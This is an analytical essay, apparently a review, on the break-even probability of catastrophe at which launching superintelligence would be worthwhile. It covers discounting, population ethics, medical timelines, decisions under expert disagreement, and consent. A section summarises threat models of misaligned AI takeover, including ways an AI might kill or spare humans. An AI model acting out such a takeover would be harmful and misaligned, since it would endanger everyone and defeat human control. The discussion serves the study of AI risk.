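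Population growth explains the second row. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, there would be about 150 times as many people as without AI. People that far in the future hardly matter under the original discounting, but they count almost fully when there is less of it. The future after a successful launch is then worth 14,000, compared with 1,234 if AI is never launched, so p* is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91.2 percent.

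Jones recognized that permanently faster population growth might look like a flaw, and gave a second example to argue that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose a fixed number of people are born every year, all with the same lifespan and yearly utility, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans doubles the population, which then stops growing. The planner would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans.

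This example shows that large risks can be worthwhile without endless population growth. But the figure is 50 percent instead of 91, and it still depends on the population doubling. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, and births fell by half as lifespans doubled, the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who counts only total years of life would then see no gain from longer lives, and p* would be zero. The 91 percent figure therefore depends on population size as much as on medicine. Most people would probably disagree with that planner, since they care about how long each person lives as well as the total.

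The figure also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones doesn't calculate p* for a case where waiting is possible, but with the same inputs and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, p* for launching at once would be about 5 percent. Someone who discounts the future very little loses only about half a percent of the future's value by waiting a year, so even moderate safety progress is worth waiting for.

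### What is bad about extinction

Binder and Jones both assume that the loss of future people is bad in itself, but philosophers disagree about this. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On what Torres calls "equivalence views", nothing else about extinction is bad, while on "further-loss views", the permanent absence of humanity is an additional loss.

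The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants. Someone with an equivalence view would say the second war is worse only because it kills more people.

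The two views also disagree about extinction without killing, in which everyone freely decides not to have children. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in this outcome. The 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres also describes a third position, that it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of its supporters reject any way of ending humanity that kills people or makes them suffer.

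Bostrom's figures for existing people leave out any loss from human extinction beyond the loss to those people. Including this further loss lowers p* by an amount that depends on its size. Utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible can arrive at astronomical numbers, and Torres cites an estimate of 10^45 digital people per century in our galaxy alone. Other reasons to count a further loss don't require such numbers. Humanity might leave important projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or the universe might lose the only beings able to tell right from wrong.

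The next table adds a further loss, expressed per living person, to Bostrom's now-or-never comparison. One lifetime means the 40 years an average person has left. The calculation assumes that humanity will continue unless a launch destroys it.

| Further loss per living person | p* without discounting | p* with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1 lifetime | 94% | 28% |
| 10 lifetimes | 76% | 7% |
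| 100 lifetimes | 25% | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a further loss, as bad as all the deaths themselves, would count one more lifetime lost per person. Without discounting, this hardly changes p*, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. So people who find the 97 percent absurd must either give humanity's future a great deal of weight or reject another part of the calculation, such as the assumption that the 1,000th year of life is worth as much as the next one.

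People who hold an equivalence view can also reject the gamble. One version that Torres describes comes from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that on this theory extinction would be wrong only if it involuntarily harmed the interests of living people. Launching superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk, so it might well be wrong even if future people have no claims.

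### Would earlier generations have gambled?

When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that if earlier generations had followed the same analysis, they would have gambled everything on a very small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Under the model, the gamble needs a better chance of success than the critic suggests. People with 40 years left should take it only if their chance of living for 1,400 years is more than 2.9 percent. On Bostrom's assumptions too, people in 1500 should have refused an alchemist's elixir that had a one-in-a-million chance of working and would kill everyone if it failed. With discounting at 3 percent, the elixir would have needed a 56 percent chance of working.

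But a weaker version of the objection succeeds. If the elixir had had a 10 percent chance of working, the undiscounted model would have favored taking it. That decision would have ignored everyone born since 1500, despite a 90 percent chance that none of them would ever live. A rule that accepts such a low chance of success also leaves little room for overconfidence, since an alchemist who mistakenly believed the chance was 10 percent would have destroyed humanity for nothing.

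A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that nobody would have been harmed by never being born. This reply is consistent with the view, but it is the claim the critic rejects. Most people are glad their ancestors didn't take such gambles, and many would say their ancestors had a duty not to.

### What living people want

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection, which doesn't depend on future people having any claims. He pointed out that a count of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weights each year of life by how good it is, leaves out things that living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

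Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He repeated that concern for children favors a later launch, while concern for parents favors an earlier one. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand by explaining it better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds, and added that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He said the wish that the world not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside.

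The last reply isn't convincing. If someone alive today wants humanity to continue after their death, a person-affecting view that respects people's preferences should count that preference, because it belongs to an existing person. One forum commenter made this point while defending Bostrom's choice of topic. With a 3 percent discount rate, counting this preference lowers p* from 44 percent to 28 percent for someone who cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own remaining life (second row of the table above).

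One reader observed that many people, both religious and secular, are suspicious of attempts to overcome death and might find a world transformed by superintelligence repellent. If they would rather keep the present world than have a successful launch, S is smaller than N and p* is negative, so they would reject even a launch that carried no risk of catastrophe.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out concern for future generations, which Haggstrom himself feels. He also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks that typical people, if asked how large a risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. This is a guess, not a survey result, and being unwilling to answer such a strange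 question is not quite the same as having a p* of zero. Still, it is a fair reason not to describe the calculated figures as what people want.

Bostrom defended the paper by arguing that working out what a view implies is useful even for someone who doesn't accept it. He also argued that governments put little weight on people who might be born thousands of years from now, or even on foreigners alive today, and that they spend much less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on services for their present citizens. He noted that his earlier papers on existential risk took an impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave.

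The critic who raised the question of earlier generations replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. The critic was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those alive lived happily. This is a good test because nobody dies early, but infertility would also deprive living people of children they want, so the example doesn't completely isolate concern for future generations.

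Another reader thought people's behavior shows little concern for the distant future, pointing to falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions and political debate that is mostly about the living. These facts are weak evidence of how people feel about extinction. People may have fewer children because of the cost or because they want other things from life, and still be horrified at the thought of no more children being born.

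Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about extinction more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. The participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction. But when they compared extinction with a catastrophe that almost wipes out humanity but allows recovery, most did not find extinction uniquely bad. Their first reaction was closer to an equivalence view than to Parfit's.

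Schubert and colleagues found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species instead of humans, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences. They concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

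The utopian case is especially relevant to superintelligence, because supporters of superintelligence promise an extremely good future. People who believe that promise may care more both about losing the future and about gaining a longer life. But the survey didn't ask how much risk people would take for a longer life, so we can't use it to estimate p*. It mainly shows that neither side can cite public opinion as if it were settled.

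### Barnett's reply to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important moral priorities. Matthew Barnett, who favors accelerating AI, argued in 2026 that even people who care about the distant future shouldn't let it decide AI policy. His first reason is that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Experts disagree even about the effects of a housing policy in 20 or 30 years. And almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years.

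Extinction looks like an exception, since an extinct species will predictably have no descendants. But Barnett argues that anyone who justifies a delay on longtermist grounds must also show that it would put the world on a permanently better course, instead of just postponing a future in which AI is in control. Binder's model assumes a permanent benefit, because in it a successful launch ends all other risks. If a risk of 0.1 percent a year remained afterwards, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years instead of a billion. Avoiding extinction today would still be very valuable, but far less so than in *Astronomical Waste*.

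Barnett's second reason is that an asteroid could leave the Earth without intelligent life, whereas AI that killed everyone would presumably continue to exist and might build a civilization that spreads through space. He calls such a takeover a catastrophe of replacement, and says it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but need not destroy the far larger value of the distant future. If so, the comparison is between the people AI might kill and the people whose lives it might save or improve.

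This reply depends on how valuable an AI civilization would be. Many people fear that it might contain no conscious beings, and therefore nobody whose life could go well. Barnett thinks this fear is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could have experiences that matter. But it is hard to be certain of this, and even a small doubt matters when so many lives are at stake. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI civilization would be worthless, and otherwise it would be exactly as good as a human one. With 10^23 lives at stake, the expected loss is 10^21 lives, more than 100 billion times the present population. If the AI civilization might instead be slightly better than a human one, the same calculation would give an enormous expected gain. The far future therefore still matters to someone who adds up lives in this way, although Barnett's argument makes it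 much less certain whether an AI civilization would be a loss or a gain.

Barnett is also skeptical that people should always be more careful when the stakes are higher. He doubts that humanity would be better off if Britain had industrialized much more slowly and cautiously, and he notes that enforcing caution usually means restricting people's freedom. The Industrial Revolution is a limited guide, however, because people could correct many of its harms later, which would be impossible after extinction.

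He does accept some delays. He says a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in the meantime. Both judgments fit the rule of thumb of about one point per year of delay for existing people. Binder's survival rule, however, would favor the ten-year delay if the background risk were 0.1 percent a year and the delay cut the launch risk from 3 percent to 2, although the chance of survival would rise only from 97.0 to 97.02 percent.

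Barnett prefers acceleration mainly because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because widespread use let people find and fix problems, and that AI is following the same pattern. Someone who expects an AI launch to be irreversible would give this evidence less weight, since engineers could learn from an air crash only because it left most people unharmed.

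## How the figure changes with the facts assumed

Even if people agree about whose lives count, the break-even probability still depends on facts about medicine and AI that nobody knows yet. Bostrom's now-or-never case assumes that a successful launch gives people a life expectancy of 1,400 years, that nothing else does, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once.

The table changes one assumption at a time, using p* = (S − N)/(S − D), where N is the value of never launching, S the value of success and D the value of failure. The first p* column counts every year equally. The second discounts at 3 percent a year, so a 40-year life counts as 18.2 years and a 1,400-year life as 32.6. The 97 percent figure is Bostrom's own, and the others are new calculations from his inputs.

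| What changes | N | S | D | p* | p* with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1,400 | 0 | 97% | 44% |
| Success has a 50% chance of bringing long life | 40 | 720 | 0 | 94% | 28% |
| Success has a 10% chance | 40 | 176 | 0 | 77% | 7% |
| Success has a 1% chance | 40 | 53.6 | 0 | 25% | 0.8% |
| Long life arrives 20 years after the launch | 40 | 865 | 0 | 95% | 21% |
| 10% chance of long life without superintelligence | 176 | 1,400 | 0 | 87% | 40% |
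| 50% chance of long life without superintelligence | 720 | 1,400 | 0 | 49% | 22% |
| Failure kills half, and survivors live 40 years | 40 | 1,400 | 20 | 99% | 61% |
| Failure kills half, and survivors live 1,400 years | 40 | 1,400 | 700 | any risk | 88% |
| Failure is as bad as 40 years of life are good | 40 | 1,400 | −40 | 94% | 28% |
| Failure is as bad as 1,400 years of life are good | 40 | 1,400 | −1,400 | 49% | 22% |

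In the last four rows, p* is the highest tolerable chance that AI takes over, whether or not it then kills everyone.

### Success without long lives

A safe launch could still leave people to age and die as they do now. Stopping aging might be harder than Bostrom expects, or the people who control the AI might not share the treatment. If a safe launch has a 10 percent chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing, S is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and p* is 77 percent. p* drops below 50 percent only if the chance of long life is below about 3 percent. Moderate doubts about medicine therefore lower p* only slightly from 97 percent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

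With discounting at 3 percent a year, the long life is worth only 1.8 times an ordinary one, so a 10 percent chance of it raises the value of success by about 8 percent, and p* is 7 percent. Someone who discounts at this rate needs to be fairly confident that a launch would bring a cure for aging before accepting a large risk to get it.

The figure also depends on how soon the cure arrives. Bostrom's models assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet he doubts that advanced AI would cut mortality quickly in the period before a launch, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. The same delays would apply after a launch unless superintelligence also changed how medicines are tested and distributed. A 20-year delay hardly affects the undiscounted figure, but it cuts the discounted one from 44 to 21 percent.

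Current AI-designed drugs show that most of the time in drug development comes after the design stage. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's fastest projects take 9 to 18 months to produce a drug candidate. After that, its chief executive Alex Zhavoronkov said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

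The trial is conventional, comparing the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Even an AI that could design such a drug instantly would save at most 18 months on one of Insilico's fastest projects, and the drug would still have to go through trials at the ordinary speed.

Rentosertib is also a long way from a cure for aging. Insilico Medicine reported in July 2026 that, in an earlier trial, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks. That is encouraging for people with this disease but weak evidence about whether any drug could keep a 90-year-old as healthy as a 20-year-old.

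These facts support the view that the need for experiments limits medicine more than a lack of intelligence does. If so, p* should be closer to the value in the delayed row of the table. But a superintelligence might pick candidates that fail less often, and very large benefits don't take long to detect. In rich countries, roughly 1 percent of 60-year-olds die each year. If a therapy gave them the 0.07 percent death rate that Bostrom assumes, a group of 5,000 would have three or four deaths in a year instead of about 50. A one-year trial could detect that difference, but not whether the protection would last for centuries. People would only need it to last until a better treatment came along.

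One drug trial can't settle this debate, because it reflects today's AI working within today's medical system, and superintelligence could change both. Still, anyone who assumes that death rates would fall on the day superintelligence is launched should explain how billions of people would get treatment so soon.

### Long lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's simplest case gives people no chance of very long life unless someone launches superintelligence. If existing people have a 50 percent chance of 1,400 years anyway, never launching gives them 720 years on average, and p* is 49 percent. When a successful launch is certain to bring long life, p* is 97 percent multiplied by the chance that people would not have got it otherwise. Each percentage point added to the chance that ordinary medicine will bring long life therefore lowers p* by about one point.

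A medical breakthrough could come from human researchers or from AI too weak to threaten anyone. Specialized AI for biology might do much of what Bostrom expects superintelligence to do, but its treatments would also have to go through the slow trials he describes. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

The date of a cure for aging matters because people must live long enough to benefit from it. If ordinary medicine were certain to stop aging in 50 years, 29 percent of people now alive would survive until then at Bostrom's constant death rate, and p* would be 69 percent. With 3 percent discounting, p* would be 41 percent, barely below the original 44, because a cure so far away is worth little today. Children are much more likely than their grandparents to be alive in 50 years, so the same forecast lowers a child's p* far more.

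An expected medical breakthrough can affect the launch decision before it happens. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, since those 50 years would carry no more risk of death than about ten years do now. His paper includes results for a sudden fall in mortality, which lengthens the best pause, but one reader complained that it never estimates how likely such a fall is. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom models safety progress in several stages with different speeds but leaves out of his main results a medical breakthrough that he says could postpone the best launch date considerably.

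p* depends on the chance of a very long life both with and without superintelligence. If superintelligence raised the chance of a 1,400-year life from zero to 20 percent, p* would be 87 percent. If it raised the chance from 40 to 60 percent, p* would be 32 percent. The gain is 20 points in both cases, but in the second, a failed launch would also cause people to lose the 40 percent chance they already had.

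### Takeovers that leave survivors

Many forecasts are about AI taking control, which might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

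Greenblatt considers three ways people could die. Rapid industrial growth might make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. He puts the chance of extinction from this at about 15 percent. The AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and he gives this a 5 percent chance of causing extinction if industrial growth doesn't. Finally, the AI might want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. He puts the chance of extinction from this at about 4 percent.

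Greenblatt expects survivors because a powerful AI would have to give up almost nothing to keep people alive. Doing so might delay industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI might accept this if it cared about people even slightly, or if it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt thinks some such motive is about 85 percent likely, but he allows for AIs that are too impatient, too busy competing with each other or too careless to act on it.

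Bostrom also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated a chance of around 50 percent that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on causes such as protecting the environment. He thought the greater danger was war between AI systems, because a few days' advantage could decide which side wins even if it makes little difference in the long run.

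The main disagreement is over whether an AI that people failed to align would still care about them a little. Greenblatt put the chance at 85 percent, while one reader of his notes put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that getting an AI to value actual human beings would take so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover. An AI with a distorted version of the goal might instead fill its computers with crude imitations of happy people. Another commenter's estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average.

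If half of people survive a takeover and live out an ordinary 40 years, the tolerable chance of takeover rises only from 97 to 99 percent without discounting, but from 44 to 61 percent with discounting. If 89 percent die, the discounted figure is 47 percent. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about fatalities should change what people do, because a takeover would make the long-run future much worse even if nobody died. That makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, but the difference between 47 and 61 percent could reverse the decision for someone who counts only the years of people now alive.

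The two estimates of deaths also require care when used in Bostrom's formula. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if the last person dies within 300 years of the takeover, so most people now alive could live out ordinary lives before an extinction in his sense. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains against their will and they would have considered that as bad as dying.

Surviving a takeover could be worse than dying in it. Greenblatt mentions that this could happen if an AI harmed people to threaten someone else who cares about them. The medicine that makes success so valuable would make this failure worse, because it could keep people alive to suffer for centuries.

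Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity, leaves 40 percent with ordinary lives and makes the other 10 percent suffer for 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. D is then 0.4 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,400, or −124 years. The tolerable chance of takeover is 89 percent, or 50 percent with discounting. If each of those bad years is ten times as bad, the figures fall to 49 and 25 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that a fairly small chance of prolonged misery can cancel the effect of many survivors, so it would be a mistake to raise p* because some people survive without also considering how they would live.

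### When nobody knows the probability

Every calculation so far has compared p* with a known chance of catastrophe. But actual estimates of that chance range from nearly zero to nearly certain, so a planner has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

The simplest way to handle disagreement about the risk is to average the estimates. If a planner trusts two experts equally, and one puts the risk of a launch at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent, the average is 25.5 percent. For a single launch, expected value depends only on this average, so the planner acts as if both experts had said 25.5 percent. That is below Bostrom's discounted break-even probability (p*) of 44 percent, so the planner launches. A worst-case planner uses the 50 percent estimate and doesn't launch.

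In *Robust Social Planning*, the economist Florian Mudekereza (2025) studies a planner who worries that every expert's beliefs may be wrong. The paper cites Jones on extinction risk from AI as an example of the kind of disagreement it addresses, but it applies the theory to medical treatment, asset prices and the wider economy, so applying it to the launch of superintelligence goes a step beyond the paper.

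Mudekereza's planner starts from a belief q and also considers other probabilities p. Each has a penalty that grows with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far p is from q. The planner values an option by finding the p that gives the lowest total of expected utility plus penalty. That total works out to

−λ log E[e^(−u/λ)]

where u is the utility of each outcome, E is the average according to q, and λ measures how much the planner trusts q. If λ is very large, departures from q are so costly that this becomes ordinary expected utility. A smaller λ gives more weight to bad outcomes.

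For a launch that brings either S or death, with death counting as zero, setting this total equal to N gives

p* = (e^(−N/λ) − e^(−S/λ)) / (1 − e^(−S/λ))

| Case | Full trust in the estimate | λ = S | λ = S/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth only, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 44% | 32% | 22% |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 96% | 94% |

At λ = S/2, Jones's planner would accept about a third as much risk as with full trust in the risk estimate. At λ = S, the break-even estimate is 2.9 percent because the planner evaluates the launch as though the risk were 7.5 percent, then adds back a penalty for departing that far from the estimate. In Bostrom's undiscounted case, the extra caution makes almost no difference because the 40 years of life at risk are so few compared with the 1,400 expected if the launch succeeds.

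In the example with two experts, the cautious planner with λ = S/2 refuses to launch because p* is 22 percent, below the same 25.5 percent average. This calculation treats life without superintelligence as certain, but it is uncertain too. A planner who was equally cautious about pandemics, wars and ordinary death rates would value N less, so p* would fall by less than the table shows.

The contrast is sharper in Jones's first model, where society chooses how many years to run AI. Suppose half the experts think AI carries no extinction risk and the other half think it carries a 2 percent risk each year. With logarithmic utility, a planner who was sure the risk was the average, 1 percent a year, would run AI for 40 years. But a planner who gives the two possibilities equal weight never switches it off. If the risk is real, humanity has probably died out after a century or two, so running AI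 longer adds little expected loss, and if there is no risk, running it longer does no harm. A worst-case planner assumes 2 percent and never switches AI on.

The same two opinions can therefore justify running AI forever or never using it, depending on whether the planner averages them or plans for the worst case. At γ = 2, averaging lengthens the run only from 4.5 years to 5, and the worst-case planner still never starts.

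Mudekereza's central result makes the choice of belief harder. A cautious planner who may adopt any individual's belief, or any average of these beliefs, ends up adopting one individual's belief and ignoring everyone else's, which Mudekereza calls behaving as a dictator. The result also appears in the February 2026 revision, titled *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*.

In the proof, the planner picks the belief that gives the highest value after allowing for error. If the choice is between launching and never launching, that belief is the least worried expert's, not the most worried expert's, because a lower chance of catastrophe makes the best option look more valuable. If the least worried expert puts the chance at exactly zero, the penalty for considering any other number is infinite, so the planner's caution has no effect. The theory therefore doesn't necessarily support a cautious policy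 on AI.

Averaging is possible again under stricter conditions, including that people want different things and share some beliefs. The planner then gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of probabilities, on the theory that they know more. An expert who considers only one probability gets all the weight, whether that probability is zero or 99 percent. This seems a poor way to combine forecasts of AI risk, where confidence may reflect temperament more than knowledge.

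In Mudekereza's treatment example, an established treatment has a value of 2, while a new one has a value of 1 according to one expert and 4 according to another. A planner who trusts both experts equally would give everyone the new treatment if he averaged their estimates, and would give it to nobody if he followed the worst-case rule. A moderately cautious planner may give it to part of the population. Nobody can limit the risk of superintelligence to part of the population in this way, because a catastrophe would also kill the people who had refused the risk.

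### Which assumptions matter most

Without discounting, p* is most sensitive to the chance of long life without superintelligence. Raising that chance from zero to 50 percent lowers p* by 49 points, while cutting the chance that success brings long life from 100 to 50 percent lowers it by only 3. With 3 percent discounting, the first change lowers p* by 22 points and the second by 16. The chance that success brings long life matters more when it is low. If it is 10 percent, the discounted p* is only 7 percent.

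Changing one assumption at a time can understate how much the 97 percent figure depends on the assumptions. Suppose success has a 50 percent chance of bringing long life, and people have a 20 percent chance of it without superintelligence. Neither assumption is extreme, but together they give a p* of 57 percent, or 17 percent with discounting, even if failure still kills everyone at once.

Researchers can already measure some of this. Death rates by age are well known, and records of past trials show how long treatments take to reach patients and how often they fail. Animal experiments and early human trials could show whether anything slows aging substantially, which would improve estimates of what ordinary medicine might achieve. Mudekereza also gives a method for estimating λ from people's choices, although their choices about familiar risks may be a poor guide to how cautious they would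 be about extinction.

The effects of superintelligence itself are much harder to measure in advance. A successful drug trial can make a cure for aging more believable, but it can't show how much sooner superintelligence would find one. No experiment can show whether Greenblatt's 50 percent or the other commenter's 89 percent is closer to the share of people who would die in a takeover.

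## Who may accept the risk for everyone

Launching superintelligence would put 8.2 billion people at risk at once, but the break-even probabilities so far describe only a planner or an average person. Individuals differ in how much they could gain or lose, and few have a say in the decision. A launch can therefore have a favorable expected value for the average person even though many people would be right to refuse it.

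### Rich and poor

In Jones's models, a rich society accepts less risk than a poor one, and the same is true of individuals. The table applies his launch model, at γ = 2, to people with different levels of consumption, assuming AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. The row for average consumption comes from Jones, and the others are new calculations.

| Consumption compared with the US average | p* with 10% growth | p* with 10% growth and mortality halved |
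|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 0.5% | 25% |
| Twice | 2.4% | 27% |
| Same | 4.9% | 29% |
| Half | 10% | 33% |
| A quarter | 21% | 42% |

If a launch carried an 8 percent risk and brought only growth, people in the last two rows should want it and everyone else should refuse it. If it also lengthened lives, the groups would differ less, because rich and poor would both gain.

The people who run AI companies are far richer than average, so if they considered only consumption, they should be the most cautious. But they may have other reasons to go ahead. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence, and Jones has suggested that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk.

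The formula can't be extended to the world's poorest people. It assigns zero utility to a year of life at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and below that it counts living as worse than death. Billions of people live on less than this and want to go on living. The poor would gain less if most of the new wealth went to other people. If growth for someone with half the average consumption rose only to 4 percent instead of 10, their p* would be 5.3 percent, about the same as the average American's.

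### Old and young

Age makes the biggest difference when waiting is possible. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, an 80-year-old with a 5 percent annual chance of dying should want to launch at once at any risk below about 32 percent. The cutoff is 8 percent for a 60-year-old with a 1 percent annual chance of dying, and about 1 percent for a 40-year-old with a 0.2 percent chance.

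Discounting also separates the break-even probabilities of older and younger people in the now-or-never comparison, so no single cutoff suits both. At 3 percent a year, p* is 76 percent for someone sure to live nine more years without superintelligence and 15 percent for someone sure to live 60 more.

Bostrom argues that this conflict strengthens the case for an early launch under prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The old, sick and poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many of them would also die before a safer launch was possible.

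Suppose a tenth of the population is old and has a death rate of 5 percent a year, while the rest have a death rate of 0.29 percent, so that the average is the actual 0.76 percent. Then p* for launching at once is 6 percent if everyone counts equally and 9 percent if the old count double. If the risk starts at 20 percent and the mix of ages stays the same, counting the old double shortens the best delay from about 11 years to about 7.

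Bostrom argues that people in rich countries can wait longer for superintelligence because they have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, which more than offsets the difference in age.

It is harder to say whether the old or the young are worse off, because a 75-year-old has fewer years left but a child has lived fewer. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines that a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and that there is one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim to it doesn't seem stronger. He finds it more plausible to give priority to people whose total lifespans will be shortest. In rich countries, these are probably people who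 are now about 80, since children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. This priority would then favor an early launch, although he is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

This argument ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. A failed launch would change the ranking, because a child killed at 10 would have had a far shorter life than a grandparent killed at 80. Bostrom's example doesn't cover this case, because both patients in it would otherwise die at the same age.

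Suppose we judge how well off people are by the total length of their lives, and give strong priority to those with short lives by valuing each life at the logarithm of its length. A 10-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 then has a p* of 58 percent for a chance of 1,400 more years, compared with 95 percent when every year counts equally. For an 80-year-old with nine years left, p* falls only from 99 to 96 percent. Waiting also looks better on this measure, since most of the people who die during a delay have already had long lives. Priority to the worse off can therefore support a shorter delay if it goes to those with the worst prospects today, or a longer delay if it goes to those whose lives turn out shortest.

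### Asking the passengers

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this driver, whose offer a sane passenger would decline, to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. In the AI case, nobody knows the probability, the stakes are far larger, and Altman has not asked the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint.

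The taxi is a poor match for Bostrom's case as an argument about how much risk is worth taking. For passengers with 40 years left, five minutes is about one four-millionth of their remaining lives, so their p* is about 1 in 4 million and the driver's 1 percent risk is about 40,000 times too high, whereas Bostrom's launch offers 35 times the life people already expect. A closer comparison would be a passenger having a heart attack when the hospital is across the bridge. That passenger might well want to jump, but the driver would still be risking the two relatives' lives and should ask them too.

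In medicine, informed consent means that patients understand a treatment and are free to refuse it. Häggström accepts that this doesn't transfer easily to large projects. Hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead if each of them had a veto, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, holds that it is wrong to speak of informed consent without one. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who are well informed about it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population and calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

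A world vote would be far more legitimate than a decision by one company, but it would normally exclude people under 18, who are about three in ten of those alive. They have the most ordinary years to lose and the most time to wait for a safer launch. A vote would also let a majority impose the risk on people who reject it. Democracies do this all the time with roads and power plants, but a citizen who loses that kind of vote usually survives and can try to reverse the decision.

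In 2023, Aaronson responded to critics who asked who gave AI companies the right to release language models. He asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the internet, and what right anyone had to take language models away again. This is a good reply to people who demand consent for every disruptive invention, but it is much weaker for a system whose own developers think it might kill everyone, since nobody believed that about the printing press.

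*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) lists features that make it worse to impose a risk: the possible harm is great, the person exposed hasn't agreed, someone else gets the benefit, or the decision-maker gains. It also distinguishes preventing something bad from providing a "pure benefit", such as making someone's pleasure more intense. Getting an injured person to hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians at slightly higher risk, but someone's enjoyment can't.

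By this test, launching to cure fatal diseases is much easier to justify than launching to make comfortable people richer, even if the expected gains are equal. But in the hospital example, the risk to pedestrians increases only slightly. Knutsson doesn't think larger benefits to others justify imposing a risk of extreme harm on people who haven't agreed to it.

### One operation for everyone

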